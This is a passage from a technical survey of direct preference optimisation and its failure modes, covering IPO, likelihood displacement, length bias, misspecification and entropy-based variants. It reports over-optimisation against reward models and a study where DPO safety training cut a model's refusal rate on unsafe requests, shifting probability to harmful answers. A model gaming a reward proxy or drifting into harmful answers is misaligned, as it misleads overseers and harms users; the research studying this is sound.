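A reward model trained on the recorded comparisons can label new responses, but the labels can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did. Swamy and colleagues therefore asked why training a reward model and sampling new responses should help. They proved that this two-stage method and direct training have the same solutions if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same rewards and the optimisation is perfect. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the model can represent the best policies. The result holds for any number of comparisons, whatever they cover.

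This result seems to contradict the coverage result of Song and colleagues because the two rest on different assumptions (Swamy, Bagnell and Wen Sun worked on both papers). The 2024 analysis limits the reward model's scores but not DPO's log-ratios, so the two methods search different sets of rewards, whereas the 2025 theorem assumes those sets are equal.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions in an experiment with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. Offline and online training both used DPO's loss with the same settings. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new pair. Online training still performed clearly better with the same number of updates. A round of online training also improved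 a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human judgements.

Several explanations failed to account for the whole gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, so extra samples weren't merely making the optimisation easier. Online training still improved the DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single policy, which means the gap didn't depend on having varied human data. Better regularisation couldn't explain it either, since every run used the same kind.

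On held-out comparisons, a separate reward model was more accurate than one that scored responses by their log-probability, and DPO's log-ratio was the least accurate. The ranking was the same when the models picked the best of many summaries. This difference on familiar data may not be general, because Lin and colleagues found separate reward models and DPO's log-ratio about equally accurate on such data (see section 10).

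Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. If so, training can find a simple, accurate reward model from limited data, and reinforcement learning has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while direct training searches all policies. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and that a much larger one did no better. They present this as the explanation with the least evidence against it, not as a proven cause.

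It revives the argument from early inverse reinforcement learning that rewards are often simpler than policies, as in the taxi model in section 4. But a modern reward model is often as large as the policy, so the argument now depends on neural networks tending to learn simple functions first. Razin and colleagues found a dependence on particular words (see section 10) that could explain the difference in accuracy even if the reward is no simpler than the policy.

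### What the older theory had foreseen

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao had already proved the need for coverage or pessimism when rewards are fitted to comparisons. DPO's log-ratios are such rewards, so the result applies directly to policies whose log-ratios are linear in known features, up to a constant for each prompt. Gao and colleagues had also measured over-optimisation with separate reward models. DPO's implicit rewards can represent the same preferences, according to its theorem, so anyone who accepted the theorem had reason to expect the same over-optimisation.

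Training can shift probability to responses that no one judged, because the loss depends on a difference and probabilities sum to one. People could have derived this from those two facts, but apparently no one had stated it. The two facts don't show how often a particular network will shift probability this way.

Compounding error, well known in imitation learning, is a weaker match for DPO's failures. None of these experiments separates the effect of mistakes that build up within a response from that of poor coverage of complete responses, so there is little basis for saying that DPO's failures confirm a prediction of Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

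Online training unexpectedly had an advantage even without new human data. The older theory explained why an agent benefits from seeing the results of its own actions, but here the only new labels come from a model trained on the old comparisons. Under ideal conditions the advantage should disappear, so it must come from how networks learn from limited data, which the older formulas do not account for.

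## 2023 to 2026: unbounded log-ratios and falling likelihoods

DPO would still have some problems with better data. Its loss depends only on the margin between two log-ratios, so it sets no upper limit on that margin when people always agree on which response is better, and no lower limit on the probability of the preferred response. Its derivation also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which no real language model can do.

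### When one response always wins

Suppose everyone prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$. Let $h$ be the difference between their log-ratios:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}.$$

DPO's loss for this pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and its derivative, $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, is negative for every $h$. The loss therefore keeps falling as the margin grows, and approaches its minimum only as the probability of $y_2$ goes to zero. Raising $\beta$ reduces the margin needed to reach a given low loss, but doesn't change this limit. The loss reaches 0.01 at $h = 46$ when $\beta = 0.1$ and at $h = 4.6$ when $\beta = 1$, and keeps falling in both cases.

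Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, concluded that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more one-sided. Small samples make this worse because they can make preferences look more one-sided than they are. If 80% of people would choose the first response, three people will all choose it 51% of the time. Many datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, note that if each prompt has just one such pair, the policies that minimise DPO's loss don't depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$.

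The two-stage method has the same problem in theory, because its best-fitting rewards are also infinite. In practice, developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), uses a bounded reward. A response's reward is the probability $p(y\succ\mu)$ that people prefer it to a random response from the policy $\mu$ that produced the data. Step 1 of DPO's derivation then gives

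$$h^\ast = \frac{p(y_1\succ\mu) - p(y_2\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

Nobody has to estimate these probabilities. Azar and colleagues proved that, on average, one can replace their difference with the recorded choices without moving the minimum. The resulting loss, where $h$ compares the chosen response with the rejected one, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

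The table shows the value of $\beta h$ that minimises each loss when many people judge a single pair.

| Share who prefer the first response | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No finite value | 0.50 |

If two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the first, IPO gives it a probability of 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99.3% at $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ still controls the distance from the reference policy. The tradeoff is that IPO drops the Bradley-Terry rewards and treats a 99% preference almost the same as a unanimous one.

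Azar and colleagues tested both losses on three possible actions, with one recorded choice for each pair, and the choices formed a consistent ranking. DPO converged to the winning action at every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference when $\beta$ was large. They didn't train a language model. IPO also over-optimised in the later tests in section 11, so a finite margin solves only part of the problem.

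Statisticians had known for decades that estimates could be infinite. In 1957, Lester Ford proved that the Bradley-Terry likelihood has a maximum at finite parameter values only if, however the options are divided into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. Two options compared only with each other fail this condition when one always wins.

Inverse reinforcement learning also had remedies. In 2014, Bilal Piot, Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin trained a classifier to imitate an expert and treated its scores as Q-values. Their loss required the expert's action to score higher than the others by a fixed margin, and they penalised the size of the reward implied by the scores, $Q(s,a) - \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. Piot later co-wrote the IPO paper.

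IQ-Learn and Inverse Preference Learning penalised squared rewards (see section 7). For a unanimous pair, adding 0.1 times the sum of the two squared rewards to the logistic loss gives a best reward margin of about 1.6. IQ-Learn's penalty usually covered only the expert's behaviour, so rewards could still become very negative for behaviour that the expert rarely showed. *LS-IQ*, which Firas Al-Hafez and colleagues published in March 2023, applied the penalty equally to the expert's and the learner's behaviour. The best reward is then proportional to

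$$\frac{\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},$$

which always lies between −1 and 1.

The unbounded margin counts as a result from earlier work, because Ford's theorem applies directly to the likelihood that DPO maximises, and several groups had already published ways to keep rewards finite.

### Preferred responses that become less likely

The margin can also grow while both responses lose probability. Arka Pal and colleagues showed in February 2024 that this happens easily when the responses are nearly identical, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one number. Their remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

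Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues traced some of the decline to the choice of reference. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and then use the result as the reference policy. If the preferred responses have the same distribution as that policy's own, their average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

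This is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall.

It can fall even without that match. In the three-response example from section 1, people who compare pairs drawn from the reference policy choose responses with an average reward of 1.107, just below the threshold of 1.143 above which a response gains probability. At the exact KL-regularised optimum, the chosen responses have therefore lost an average of 0.036 in log-probability, and the rejected ones 0.450. A small decline can be part of the correct solution, so it is not by itself a reason to assume that training has failed.

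The declines in language models can be much larger. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the effect likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To find the cause, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, first fine-tuning on the preferred answer and then applying DPO. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

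| Model | Preferred and rejected token | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

The third row is harmless, since the model still agrees but spells the word differently. In the other rows, training the model to prefer one of two similar answers made an opposite answer more likely. Training on a single prompt with one-token answers mostly avoids the limited model capacity, long responses and conflicting training examples that earlier explanations relied on.

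Razin and colleagues attribute the effect to the tokens' output vectors. A token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the model's representation of the prompt (see section 10). DPO moves that representation towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected one's. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in the same direction as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's.

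A small example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose each vector has one number for agreement and one for emphasis, with $(1,0)$ for "Yes", $(-1,0)$ for "No" and $(-2,1)$ for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction $(-1,0)-(-2,1) = (1,-1)$. A step equal to that vector changes the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 1, −1 and −3.

| | Yes | No | Never | Odds of No against Never |
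|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.100 | 0.850 | 0.050 | 17 |
| After one step | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.004 | 126 |
| After two steps | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.0001 | 928 |

DPO's loss falls at each step, although the model now usually gives the opposite answer. The example keeps the output vectors fixed, but real training also changes them, which helps the preferred token. The result therefore depends on which effect is larger.

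For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with a score built from the model's internal representations. If $H_w$ is the sum of the representations from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement. Other similarity measures, based on shared tokens or on the same representations, didn't reliably identify these pairs.

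The effect matters for safety because two refusals of the same harmful request can be very similar. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this and worked better than adding an imitation term to the loss.

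Another option is to limit how much a pair's combined probability can change during training. *C2-DPO* (2025) does this, and shows that many variants of DPO share the problem. In the "No" and "Never" example, the combined probability falls from 0.90 to 0.135, so a limit would stop the shift to "Yes". But too tight a limit would prevent the model from reaching the optimum in the three-response example, where the combined probability of A and B has to fall from 0.8 to 0.529.

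The closed-form optimum, known before 2023, implies the mild version of this failure, as the three-response example shows, but apparently no one had stated it by then. The catastrophic version was unforeseen because it depends on the geometry of a network's representations, which the older formulas leave out.

### Longer and longer responses

In March 2024, Ryan Park and colleagues, including Rafailov, Ermon and Finn, reported that DPO-trained models wrote much longer responses than those in the training data, even though the preferred responses in that data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.

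The closed-form optimum explains how a slight bias toward longer responses can have a large effect. Suppose each extra token adds 0.01 to a response's implicit reward. If two responses are equally good but one is 50 tokens longer, people choose the longer one 62% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer response by $e^{5}$, or about 148. A separate reward model with the same bias would lead to the same policy, so DPO isn't the source of the bias.

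Park and colleagues corrected it by subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the KL-regularised objective, where $|y|$ is the length of the response. Solving for the original reward, as in step 2, adds $\alpha|y|$ to the implicit reward, and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big).$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the difference in length fully accounts for the 62% preference in the example, so the log-ratios of the two responses no longer need to differ. Park and colleagues reported length-controlled win rates up to 20% higher than before.

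Stiennon and colleagues had already found in 2020 that length explained part of people's preference for their model's summaries, so the length bias had been reported earlier for rewards of the same Bradley-Terry form. Its exaggeration could have been derived with one substitution into the closed form. Neither result explains the experimental finding in section 11 that small models rely more on length than large ones do.

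### Policies that the model can't represent

A language model can represent only the distributions that its parameters allow, and training explores only some of those. Hu and colleagues proved that under such constraints, DPO and the KL-regularised objective can have different optima, even when the reward is exactly right. They confirmed this in an example with three responses, where the two methods reached the same policy without a constraint, but increasingly different policies as the same penalty on squared probabilities grew.

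Developers can't just remove the constraints, because with one judgement per pair they need something like early stopping to keep the model close to the reference policy, and early stopping is itself a constraint that can break the equivalence. Hu and colleagues conclude that DPO's practical success doesn't necessarily come from its connection with the two-stage method. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore rederives DPO from a Gaussian estimation problem that doesn't rely on the equivalence.

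*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that when no available policy has log-ratios that match the true reward, DPO finds the closest match to people's choices, weighting each pair of responses by its number of comparisons. The result then depends on which pairs people happened to compare most.

Their example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a model with one parameter, $\theta$. The model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$. Raising $\theta$ therefore makes the first response more likely and the second, which has the highest reward, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. The table shows the result for $\beta = 10$ and unlimited comparisons.

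| Policy | $\theta$ | First response (reward 1) | Second response (reward 2) | Third response (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 0.100 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, equal numbers for each pair | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| Best KL-regularised policy | −0.053 | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.018 |

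In the second row, DPO makes the best response the least likely and leaves the model worse than before training. The two-stage method can't lower the average reward if it has the correct reward and optimises it exactly. The reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so the failure doesn't require missing data. It doesn't require noisy labels or poor optimisation either. But a one-parameter model is an extreme case, and the example doesn't show how often the same failure occurs in models with billions of parameters.

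Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number $\delta(y)$ to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. To keep these numbers from simply replacing the policy's log-ratios, a penalty pushes them towards satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] = 0.$$

When $\beta$ is large, adding such numbers to the reward does not change the best available policy. In the example, the condition requires the first two responses to have the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1.5 for both and zero for the third, the model can match the true rewards exactly at $\theta = -0.05$, regardless of which pairs people compared. This $\theta$ is close to the best value in the table.

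The method was tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly after training on either general preference data or questions from the benchmark itself.

| Method | General preference data | MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.37 | 25.37 |
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
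| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPO-Positive | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

A separate test checked whether three models scored correct answers above incorrect ones. AuxDPO had the largest gains in every comparison except one, where IPO did better on MMLU-Pro with a smaller Llama model after general training. These results support AuxDPO, but they don't show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores, because the extra variables may also help in other ways.

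Hu and colleagues raise a further objection, that DPO changes a reference policy that is already good. This applies equally to the KL-regularised objective. If the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in proportion to how strongly people prefer each one, DPO at $\beta = 1$ changes them to 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022. The two-stage method has the same optimum because it is meant to increase reward, not to reproduce the proportions of people's choices.

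*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that the two methods are equivalent only if the optimal policy gives the response that people prefer a higher probability than its rival. When this condition fails, DPO can improve on the reference policy and still favour the worse response. For example, if the reference policy gives the worse of two responses a probability of 90%, the reward difference is 1 and $\beta = 1$, the KL-regularised optimum still gives it a probability of 77%. With an unrestricted policy, DPO and two-stage RLHF share this optimum, so the paper's objection is to how strongly the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a bad reference.

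The misspecification failure could have been derived from existing work, but no one had stated it. White had shown in 1982 that maximum likelihood with a wrong model finds the model's closest fit to the data, and that this fit depends on how the data were sampled. DPO is a maximum likelihood method, and its derivation explicitly assumes an unrestricted policy. Go and colleagues had also noted a related effect of limited networks in early 2023 (see section 8).

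### Replacing the reference with entropy

Some variants of DPO drop the reference policy to save memory and computation. The most prominent is SimPO, which Yu Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the chosen response should lead. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derived most of this loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, step 2 gives $r = \beta\log\pi^\ast + \beta\log Z$, and $Z$ cancels as usual. The division by length and the margin don't follow from the derivation. Meng and colleagues added them for practical reasons, since raw log-probabilities depend heavily on length.

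SimPO does well on fixed datasets, so Çağatan and Akgün asked whether an entropy bonus could also replace the KL penalty when a model trains on its own new responses. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with a separate reward model and a policy gradient method. The only planned difference between the two versions was the term subtracted from the reward:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

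They divided the second by length because a model could otherwise collect a larger entropy bonus just by writing more.

| Model | Entropy bonus, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Over-optimised | Stable | Stable |
| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised, no better than before training | Stable |
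| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable | Stable |

Even the stable runs give little evidence that the bonus helps, because the smallest model improved about as much without it. In runs that over-optimised, the bonus grew during training. Limiting the size of each policy update didn't prevent the 2.8-billion-parameter model from collapsing. Reversing the bonus's sign to reward lower entropy prevented collapse in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

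As the policy moves away from the reference, the KL penalty grows and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead increases for any response to which the policy assigns low probability, whether or not the response makes sense.

A rough calculation shows how strong this pull can be. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards random text of the same length. There are about $10^{113}$ possible texts of 24 tokens (see section 1). If $10^{30}$ of them were sensible, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ would write mostly nonsense unless sensible texts earned a reward at least 19 higher than nonsense. Dividing the bonus by length lowers this threshold to 0.8, but the gap could still be too small if the reward model overrates some kinds of nonsense.

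Çağatan and Akgün found that, during DPO training on a fixed dataset, the reference policy's log-probability margin between the chosen and rejected responses stayed within a narrow range. They suggest that SimPO's constant margin can therefore largely replace the reference policy. They also report being unable to reproduce the results of $\chi$PO, the pessimistic method from section 11.

The experiments cover one task, with one run per setting, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be chance. The contrast with the KL penalty is more convincing, because the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed with all six bonus sizes.

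In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to keep the policy away from text that the reward model can't score sensibly (see section 1). Dropping the reference and keeping only an entropy bonus removes that protection.
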